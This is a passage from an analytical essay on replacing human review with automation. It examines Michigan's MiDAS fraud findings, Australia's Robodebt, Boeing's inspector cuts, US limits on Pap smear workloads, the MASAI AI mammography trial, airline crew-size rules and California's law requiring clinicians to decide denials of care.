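The fund's balance rose partly because the state spent very little from it, so income is a better guide. Over the first three years of MiDAS, the fund took in about $58 million more than it would have if income had stayed at its 2012–13 level. Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the increase came from wrongly accused people. It was probably less than half, because the state later refunded $20.8 million, which included repaid benefits as well as penalties.

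The agency gained money from a false accusation until somebody made it pay the money back, so the incentive was real even if critics exaggerate the sum. In 2015 legislators allowed the state to spend the fund on job training as well as on running the agency, and in December 2016 they took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### Who paid, and what Michigan restored

Most people received no refund when the agency reversed its finding against them, often because it had not yet collected any money. Of the 6,872 reversals with published reasons, 13 per cent led to a refund. People whose money the agency had taken could wait years to get it back. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He declared bankruptcy, went without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement before a judge dismissed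 the charge.

In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled for $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. Only people whose money the state had taken without a proper hearing could share in the settlement. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, estimates that there were about 3,000 of them, which works out to less than $7,000 each on average before legal fees.

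Including the refunds, Michigan paid back about $41 million, less than it had expected to save in 14 months from the 2012 layoffs. The state's accounts do not include the homes and jobs people lost, or their bankruptcies. The officials themselves did not pay. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court found Moffett-Massey and Geskey immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The court noted that all four had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was illegal.

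The agency says trained staff have decided all fraud cases since August 2015. Lawyers for claimants doubted this at first, and in May 2016 John Philo of the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding cases automatically. The federal settlement of February 2017 put the new practice in writing, and a state law that took effect that April forbids the agency to base a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy found by a computer. According to the Michigan Legislature's analysis of the bill, an employee or agent must also examine the case. To address the averaging error, the law requires the agency to have weekly wage figures from the employer before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings (Senate Fiscal Agency, 2016). Because examiners were often wrong when they used averaged wages, this requirement may have mattered more than the one for human review.

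The law still let the state stop payments before a person had looked at a claim, because a fraud flag was not a finding of guilt. When the pandemic struck in 2020, software flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. Kohl reports that the agency also still collects some debts that stem from old errors, on the ground that the decisions became final when people missed the 30-day deadline.

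### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, had compared benefit records with tax records for years before it automated the work. A mismatch was only a reason to look further, because benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight and the tax office usually had a total for a much longer period. An officer would ask the person for an explanation and could get payslips from the employer. This was slow, and officers handled about 20,000 cases a year.

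In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government promised to save about A$1.7 billion over five years through tougher checks on welfare payments. The main new measure, which became known as Robodebt, started on a small scale that July. At the scheme's height, the welfare agency sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had once handled in a year. It stopped asking employers for payslips and told recipients to find them instead, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If a recipient did not answer or could not find the records, software spread the income from the tax record evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

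A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a benefit of $600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims the benefit for the other half. The worker correctly reports no income and receives $600 for each of 13 fortnights, or $7,800. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be $150. Although the worker owes nothing, the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and issues a demand for $5,850.

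Averaging gives the right answer for a person with a steady income, but when income is uneven it can hide a real debt. Under the same rules, someone who earns $200 every second fortnight should lose $50 of benefit each time, or $650 over a year. Averaging treats this as $100 a fortnight, which does not reduce the benefit. But people who move in and out of work are the ones who claim unemployment benefits, so the mistakes tended to go against them.

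The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the proposed averaging did not fit the law on benefits, but the proposal that went to the cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that also went against averaging, and the department left it as a draft.

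Outsiders found the same flaw. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have led to a published decision on the point, but it accepted each loss and kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

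The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful. Later that month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Officers once again had to find other evidence of what a person had earned each fortnight.

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government gave up the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The refunds and compensation come to more than A$1.3 billion, not counting legal and administrative costs, compared with a promised saving of A$1.7 billion. Two mothers told the commission that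 their sons had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

### Boeing's inspectors and the door plug

At Boeing, quality inspectors check and sign for many of the jobs mechanics do on an aircraft. In 2019 the *Seattle Times* reported that, to save on labour, Boeing planned to remove about 450 inspectors that year and roughly as many in 2020. For jobs that mechanics nearly always did correctly, Boeing wanted to rely on better tools and the mechanics' own checks.

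Deming's inspection rule could support dropping checks on tasks that rarely go wrong, unless a mistake would be very costly. The machinists' union, which represents Boeing's inspectors, objected that mechanics would be approving their own work. The union had jobs to protect, but its objection was sound, because a mechanic who misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again when checking it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also objected, and Boeing restored some of the inspections. It is hard to say how many defects the cuts let through, because Boeing made them task by task and then laid off thousands of other workers during the pandemic.

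On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, did not name the inspector cuts as a cause in its June 2025 findings, although many people connect them with the accident.

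The four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory in September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could repair some rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a record whenever workers removed a part, and that record would have led to an inspection after they put it back. No one made the record, so inspectors had no reason to check the plug after workers closed it without the bolts. Interior panels then covered the plug, and the aircraft made about 150 flights before it came off.

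The NTSB blamed Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" to make sure that workers followed the rules for removing parts. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with this process. More inspectors might not have helped, because inspection depended on a form that the workers being inspected had to fill in themselves, and nobody told the existing inspectors that there was anything to inspect.

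Boeing bore much more of the loss than either benefit agency did. It paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation, and the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing also added inspections at its own factory and its supplier's.

### How long the errors lasted

| Case | Began | Stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS automatic fraud findings | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months |
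| Robodebt averaging | July 2015 | November 2019 | 52 months |
| Boeing's inspector cuts | 2019 | Partly reversed, in stages | No single end date |
| Missing bolts on one aircraft | September 2023 | January 2024 | Under 4 months |

The missing bolts were discovered soonest because the failure was physical and public. A false debt looks the same as a true one in an agency's records, and if the person pays it, it looks like a success. According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS collected $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter, twice what the agency had collected in the quarter before. A manager who saw only that figure would have concluded that the old examiners had been too lenient.

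Each month of delay added many more errors. Michigan produced about 2,000 wrong findings a month. The Australian government identified some 470,000 debts for refund in 2020, or about 9,000 for each month of the scheme.

Appeals were a poor warning system in both countries, although the agencies lost many of them. Only about 7 per cent of Michigan's fraud cases ended in an appeal. People who did not appeal were unaware of the accusation, missed the deadline, could not afford a lawyer or assumed that the government was right. Successful appeals showed the agencies that their method was faulty, but nobody with the power to stop it had to act on the pattern of losses.

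Internal warnings faced a different obstacle, because lawyers in both agencies could advise against the method but not stop it, and the people who could stop it were answerable for the savings. By the time tribunal members were ruling against Robodebt, the government had already counted those savings in its budget, so stopping would have left ministers with a shortfall to cover. Boeing's inspectors had a union and a regulator that could insist on changes, which probably explains why some of their checks were restored without a court case. But the regulator had known about Boeing's trouble with removed parts and had not made the company fix it.

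Both agencies could have discovered the problem by checking a few of their own cases, without a leaked memo or a lawsuit. If 70 per cent of Michigan's findings were wrong from the start, an examiner who reopened ten at random and phoned the people concerned would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least four mistakes.

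## Workload limits and second readings in medical screening

American laboratories that read cervical smears must recheck a sample of their own decisions, which the benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia did not do. Federal rules also limit how many slides a person may read in a day. Both requirements come from a law Congress passed in 1988, after a national scandal over laboratories that had missed cancers.

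A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells spread on a glass slide. A technician called a cytotechnologist searches thousands of cells under a microscope for any that could turn into cancer. Most slides are normal, so a technician who barely looks will still be right most of the time. Because abnormal cells are rare, even a careful technician can easily miss them. If a laboratory reports an abnormal smear as normal, the woman may learn of the mistake only when she has symptoms.

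### Paid by the slide

Doctors could make money by sending Pap smears to a cheap laboratory and charging the patient more than the laboratory's fee, as the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* explained. Some laboratories kept their prices low by paying technicians for each slide. In November 1987, Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that technicians at high-volume laboratories were hurrying through far more smears than experts thought safe. His series won a Pulitzer Prize the next year.

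California already had a limit, but it was easy to avoid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, a laboratory could not ask a technician to read more than 75 slides a day, but the technician could volunteer to read more. Laboratories that paid by the slide gave technicians a reason to volunteer. One woman's smears went to three laboratories before a fourth found the abnormal cells.

In April 1989 state officials shut Central Pathology, the largest smear laboratory in Southern California, after an inspection found an error rate of 21 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they ordered it to contact hundreds of thousands of women whose smears it had called normal over the previous five years and offer to pay for new tests. *State Sues Labs, Seeking $3 Million, Free Pap Tests*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the state sued as well, citing 234 of the 1,103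 smears in its survey as misdiagnosed.

Three professional associations opposed the federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) reports that their members argued that none of the "Pap mills" responsible for the errors had professional accreditation. This suggests that voluntary standards could be used to tell good laboratories from bad ones. But patients did not usually choose the laboratory, and doctors who chose one on price had little reason to ask about accreditation.

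### What each clause prevents

Federal regulators began to enforce the new rules in September 1992. The main clauses each close off a way to make checking cheaper:

| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every workplace | Technicians volunteering for extra slides, or taking a second job at another laboratory |
| Reading 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and shorter shifts have proportionally lower limits | Reading a day's slides in an evening |
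| A supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based on their results, and reconsiders it every six months | Treating 100 as a quota for everyone |
| A qualified person rechecks at least 10 per cent of cases read as negative before the laboratory reports them, including some chosen at random and some from women at high risk | Leaving negative results unchecked, or rechecking only easy slides |
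| When a smear shows a serious abnormality, the laboratory looks again at the woman's negative smears from the past five years | Never learning about earlier misses |
| The laboratory records how many slides each person reads and for how many hours | Hiding an excessive workload from inspectors |

At the maximum, a technician has 4.8 minutes for each slide. Someone who reads for four hours may read only 50. When work increases, a laboratory whose technicians are all at their limit has to hire more of them or turn smears away, whereas a newspaper can publish twice as many stories with the same number of editors. In 1990, when the federal limit was reportedly 80 slides, technicians' salaries in the Los Angeles area had risen from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000 in two years, and smears had become more expensive.

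Rechecking a tenth of the negative cases catches few of the missed ones. Suppose a technician reports 16,000 smears a year as negative, and 80 of them are really abnormal. A random recheck of 1,600 will include about eight of the 80, so roughly nine in ten of the missed cases will still be reported as negative. The recheck is more useful for measuring the technician's accuracy, but that takes time. Over six months, a typical technician would have about four misses in the sample, and one who missed twice as many would have about eight. By chance alone, the typical technician would have eight or more about one time in 20. Including slides from women at high risk helps the same number of rechecks find more errors.

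Each reader must also pass a yearly test, usually of ten slides. The test became a national requirement in practice only in 2005. Ten slides are too few to measure skill well. If all slides counted equally and the pass mark were nine out of ten, a technician who reads 90 per cent of slides correctly would fail about one test in four, and one who reads 80 per cent correctly would pass more than one in three. The real scoring is stricter about missed cancers, which makes the test better at stopping dangerous readers, but the sample is still small.

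### Compliance and accuracy

According to the US public health agency CDC, the federal regulator closed ten cytology laboratories as a threat to public health between 1992 and 1994, less than 1 per cent of those with a certificate. The closures show that the regulator was willing to use its powers, but the low number could mean either that most laboratories followed the rules or that inspectors missed those that didn't.

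Inspectors were still finding violations of the workload rules in the first half of 2024, when they cited at least three laboratories. One had no proper procedure for reducing the limit on short shifts, and two had not ensured that they recorded slides and hours. These lapses do not prove that anyone read too fast, but without the records an inspector cannot rule it out.

It is much harder to show that the law saved lives. Deaths from cervical cancer in the United States had been falling for decades before 1988, and laboratories later adopted better ways of preparing slides and tests for the virus that causes most cases. The law's effect also depends on the price of a test. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992) describes how supporters expected fewer missed cancers while opponents expected more expensive tests. If better reading raised the share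 of abnormal smears that laboratories detect from 80 to 90 per cent, but the higher price led 11 per cent of women to skip the test, the gain would disappear.

Some in the field have considered the limit too high. Gary Gill, a cytology consultant, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower number would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone was not enough (Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*). Under the rule, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or 100 if a technician also examines other kinds. This would give a technician who reads only cervical slides at least six minutes for each.

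### When a machine chooses what people see

The limit of 100 slides was based on a person looking at the whole slide. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine, the ThinPrep imager, that scans a slide and picks out a small number of areas, called fields of view, for a technician to examine. If anything in them looks abnormal, the technician must examine the whole slide.

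CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA allowed 200 slides a day with this machine and 170 with FocalPoint, a rival that came five years later. Both limits required a workday of at least eight hours and included the time for examining whole slides, but they left room for abuse. If 60 of a technician's 200 slides needed a full examination of 4.8 minutes each, those examinations would take 288 minutes and leave less than a minute for the selected areas of each slide.

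The FDA and the agency that enforces CLIA therefore clarified how laboratories should count slides. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the selected areas, one if it gets a full examination, and one and a half if it gets both. The total still may not exceed 100. A technician who looks only at selected areas can read 200 slides, but if 30 per cent of them also need a full examination, the limit falls to 125. This method counts human work rather than machine output, so a faster machine does not by itself reduce the time a person has for each task.

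Technologists had reason to want some flexibility. Roberson (2012), in comments to the same committee, pointed out that the 100-slide limit predated automated screening and much of the technology technologists now use. If software enters data and finds the right part of the slide, a technologist can safely read more slides in the same time. How many more has to be measured for each new machine, so no fixed number in a regulation will be right for all of them.

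In early 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius, a digital system that uses AI to select images of cells from a scanned slide for display on a screen. Under CLIA, where a person reviews only part of a slide, a laboratory may exceed 100 slides only if the manufacturer's instructions give a higher limit, and it must follow those instructions. Slides that need a full manual examination remain subject to the ordinary limit. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in a high limit, so it matters a great deal how carefully the FDA examines the evidence for it. A slide limit also cannot protect a woman whose abnormal cells are outside the images the software selects.

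### Two readers in Europe, one in America

European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), although a shortage of experienced radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each one.

A second reading finds relatively few extra cancers for the work involved. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which second readings found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,270. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed they assume, each extra cancer takes about 45 hours of a radiologist's time. This may well be worth it, but it is a lot of time where radiologists are scarce.

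The difference between the two continents comes mostly from how they organise and pay for screening. European programmes usually invite women every two or three years, and a public programme can require and fund both readings. American women often have a mammogram every year, and insurers generally pay for one reading. If an American radiologist misses a slow-growing cancer, another may find it a year later, while in Britain the next invitation comes after three years. American radiologists also recall about one woman in ten for further tests, several times the rate in Sweden. Recalling more women catches some cancers that would otherwise be missed, but causes many more false alarms.

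A second reading is not always independent. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that Germany requires two independent radiologists. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided. This makes it easier to discuss a doubtful image, but may also make the second reader more likely to repeat the first reader's mistake.

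### The MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in Skåne tested whether AI could replace most second readings. They randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and only 172 women who came for screening declined to take part.

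In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists were told to look at each image first without the marks, and to recall women in the top 1 per cent for risk unless the finding was obviously false.

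The 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues planned a safety check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. Nobody at the *New York Times* or Michigan's unemployment agency set a comparable limit before cutting review.

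*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, and which tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening.

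| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer numbers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In the AI group, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the hours saved, but at 50 readings an hour, the 48,444 fewer readings would have saved about 970 hours, minus any extra time radiologists spent on the AI's marks.

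Radiologists in the AI group recalled only 39 per cent of the women whom the software had placed in the highest-risk 1 per cent, so they did not simply obey it. This is reassuring about automation bias, at least when the software flags too many women, but it does not show how carefully radiologists looked at the images it scored as low-risk. Of the first 80,000 women, 30,464 were in the AI group and had scores of 1 to 7. Screening found only six cancers among them, or about one in 5,000.

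### Less review without worse results

Human review shrank, although a person still looked at every mammogram. About 92 per cent of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The evidence so far indicates that patients did not fare worse. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent.

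The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20 per cent, so the result only just met their standard. A rise of 18 per cent would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women. Screening programmes should know about this risk, although it is unlikely given that the AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers.

The trial also removed most second readings at the same time as it gave the remaining readers software that points to suspicious areas. The software may have found more cancers than the missing readers would have, but a second reader could still have found some of the rest. A third group, with AI and two radiologists for everyone, would have shown how many. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with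 AI and 5.7 without it. This suggests that programmes can get at least some of the benefit without cutting review, though the women were not randomly assigned, so the size of the gain is less certain than in MASAI.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have come to light later or would never have caused harm. Treating the harmless ones is a drawback of screening. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, which suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. The next round of screening should help settle this if it finds fewer advanced cancers in women from the AI group.

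MASAI also tested only one AI program, one make of X-ray machine and one group of mostly experienced radiologists. The second readings in its comparison group were not independent, so AI might do less well against two doctors who cannot see each other's answers. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time. The Polish endoscopy study gives some reason to watch for this. Lång and colleagues also say that any screening programme that adopts AI must monitor the AI's performance, since manufacturers keep updating the software.

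In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI all read the same women's mammograms, so researchers could compare combinations of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI and one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2 per cent fewer, which was within the trial's accepted margin. The review advises against averaging this trial with MASAI, because the two were designed to answer different questions. Removing the last human reader is a much bigger step than removing the second, because nobody would be left to reject the AI's false alarms.

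### Who has replaced the second reader

By late 2026, Sweden and Denmark had gone furthest in adopting AI-supported reading. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, said that many Swedish regions had already begun to use it. In Denmark's Copenhagen region, reading work fell by 33.5 per cent after the change, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 and false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. These figures compare women screened before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Regions run the screening in both countries, so one region can drop the second reader while another keeps it.

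Germany kept its requirement for two radiologists during its AI study. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI in October 2026 because of growing demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

Britain is running its own trial, EDITH, before it decides. The trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 with £10 million of public money and will extend to 30 screening sites. According to the trial registry ISRCTN, it will include 660,000 women and compare three methods: two human readers, AI in place of the second reader, and AI that selects which images need a second reader. Each clinic will use a method chosen at random each day. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women they can ask for their images to be read without AI.

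At least one radiologist will read every image in the UK's large trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening. The National Health Service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current system (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua News Agency). This keeps a second reader as the default and requires those who want to remove one to prove their case, whereas copy editors had to justify keeping their jobs when newspapers cut their copy desks.

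Radiologists could spend the time saved on other patients who are waiting. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final MASAI paper, said that AI could free them for other clinical work and perhaps shorten waiting times, according to AJMC's *Change is Coming*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the British trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

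A health service that trains fewer readers because of AI may find the decision hard to reverse. About 2.1 million women a year attend breast screening in Britain, which means 4.2 million readings if two people read each mammogram. At 5,000 readings a year each, that is enough work for 840 readers. A 44 per cent cut in readings would leave enough for about 470. If a software update later began to miss cancers, the service would need the other 370 back, and training a radiologist takes years.

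## Laws that require a qualified person to decide

Laws that require a qualified person to make or check a decision usually let the employer choose how long that takes. Few limit the reviewer's workload, as the American rule on slides does. The laws also differ in what qualification the person needs, when the person must act, whether they can change the outcome and who inspects compliance. The rules for airline crews are among the oldest and most detailed.

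### The end of the flight engineer

Airliners used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. In 1948, after a series of accidents, US regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. An inspector could enforce this by checking the aircraft's papers and counting the crew. But weight is a crude measure of how much work a crew has to do. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight limit for new types of aircraft and began setting the minimum crew by workload. It approved the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967.

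Pilots' unions kept a third person in the cockpit for longer at some airlines. A federal arbitration panel ordered three-person crews on United's 737s in 1970, and pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two. The Wien pilots accepted two-person crews in 1979, which left United and Western as the only US airlines with three people in a 737 cockpit.

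The dispute flared up again in 1980, when the FAA approved a larger jet, the DC-9-80, to fly with a crew of two. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its chairman, John McLucas, had once run the FAA, the agency whose decision he was reviewing. The other two members came from NASA and the Air Force.

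ALPA argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft, relieve overloaded pilots and help if one of them fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the engineer's work, and that a bored third person could distract the other two. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. They expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

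The accident statistics were less decisive than either side claimed. Boeing found that jets with two crew members had the better record, but a critic at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents by their official causes and found the opposite. US airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights in 1980, but that was an excellent year for crews of both sizes. A 1969 study by United and ALPA found that the third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and missed procedures than either pilot. But the study relied on observations by Boeing 737 pilots, and McLucas and colleagues found that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

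Still, the task force could draw on about 15 years of experience with two-person jets. It also recommended protections such as banning unnecessary conversation at critical moments and training pilots to recognise when a colleague was becoming incapacitated. Newspapers that cut their copy desks had much less evidence that the remaining staff could do the work.

### Why two pilots remain

Two rules now determine the size of an American airline crew. A manufacturer must first show that the crew it proposes can handle the workload. Whatever the tests find, under the FAA's operating rules for airlines "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots". One person doing two licensed jobs at once doesn't satisfy the rules either. Under these operating rules, better automation could therefore replace the flight engineer but not the second pilot.

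The FAA's *AC 25.1523-1* (1993) explains how manufacturers can test crew workload. One method compares the time a pilot needs for a set of tasks with the time available, in normal flight and in emergencies. The manufacturer then confirms the results in a simulator or in the air, with bad weather, heavy traffic, broken equipment and realistic working hours. The FAA strongly recommends including pilots who fly similar aircraft for a living, not just test pilots. The tests must also show that the remaining crew can land safely if one member becomes completely incapacitated at any point in the flight.

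The guidance reports that between January 1980 and July 1989, pilots on US airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, about five times a year, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally each time. In private flying there were 262 cases and 180 deaths, and the FAA attributed all the deaths to having only one pilot. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a private pilot who faints and recovers may not report it, and private aircraft differ from airliners in many other ways. But the 51 airline cases alone are good evidence that the second pilot is sometimes essential.

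Airline rules protect pilots' skill as well as their number, which matters when automation does much of the flying. Under eCFR, each pilot must have completed training and a flight check or its equivalent within the past 12 months, and captains need further flight training every six months. An FAA inspector must watch a newly promoted captain on at least one flight. Smaller commercial operators face looser rules, but eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* still requires a second pilot on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, and on a smaller one if its operating limitations or flight manual require two.

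An FAA exemption let some owners of Cessna Citation jets fly alone, after special training, in aircraft that normally require two pilots. The FAA withdrew it in September 2026 because a review had found "widespread non-compliance" (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption had existed for 40 years, and its end affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). When a regulator lets a company replace a person with a procedure, it has to inspect the procedure, which is harder than checking that the person is there. An inspector can see whether a second pilot is in the cockpit, but has to examine training records, and perhaps the training itself, to know whether a lone pilot has met the conditions.

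### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault asked European regulators to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other rested. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that airlines could then use two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four. The manufacturers said this would ease a pilot shortage and let the resting pilot sleep properly in a rest area instead of napping in the seat. The pilot flying alone would have to meet higher health and experience standards.

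The airline would halve its pilot hours on a flight that now needs four pilots. But the manufacturers' argument about rest is reasonable, because a tired pair may be less alert than one rested pilot with another in reserve. Francis (2025) reports in *RCO Update* that ALPA responds that countries with tired pilots should have better rest rules. That would address fatigue directly, but it would cost airlines more.

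The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to study the idea. They delivered their risk assessment, *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), in June 2025. EASA concluded that with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The unsolved problems included how to detect that the lone pilot had fallen asleep or become ill, who would cross-check that pilot's actions, and what would happen when the pilot needed the toilet. A resting pilot woken to take over may also be groggy for some time.

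EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, and they had not met it. That does not prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise is more dangerous. In 1981, advocates of smaller crews could point to thousands of flights a day with two-person crews, but advocates of flying with one pilot had no comparable airline record. The second pilot is also harder to replace than the engineer was, because when the engineer left, the aircraft still had a spare pilot awake at the controls.

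EASA had already moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It now plans to develop "smart cockpits", which would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to test them first with two pilots on duty. By September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). If the new equipment works well, data from the two-pilot tests could become the manufacturers' best argument for removing a pilot.

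Pilots' unions claim much of the credit for the delay. Francis, who writes for ALPA, reports that they lobbied the UN's aviation body and persuaded 190 members of the US House and 35 senators to sign letters in support of keeping two pilots in the cockpit. ALPA's president recalled talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. The lobbying probably made a change politically harder, but EASA's stated reasons were technical. ALPA also failed to save the flight engineer's job when the evidence was against keeping it.

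### Doctors who deny treatment

Cigna's claim reviewers were licensed doctors, so a law that only required a doctor's signature would not have stopped them from rejecting claims in 1.2 seconds. Long before California added rules on AI, it allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider what the patient's own doctor recommended, along with the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

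An insurer can still approve a request without a clinician. This is a sensible way to target review, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Software can still sort requests and gather evidence, and it could perhaps draft a recommendation for the clinician, although the law forbids it to replace the clinician's decision.

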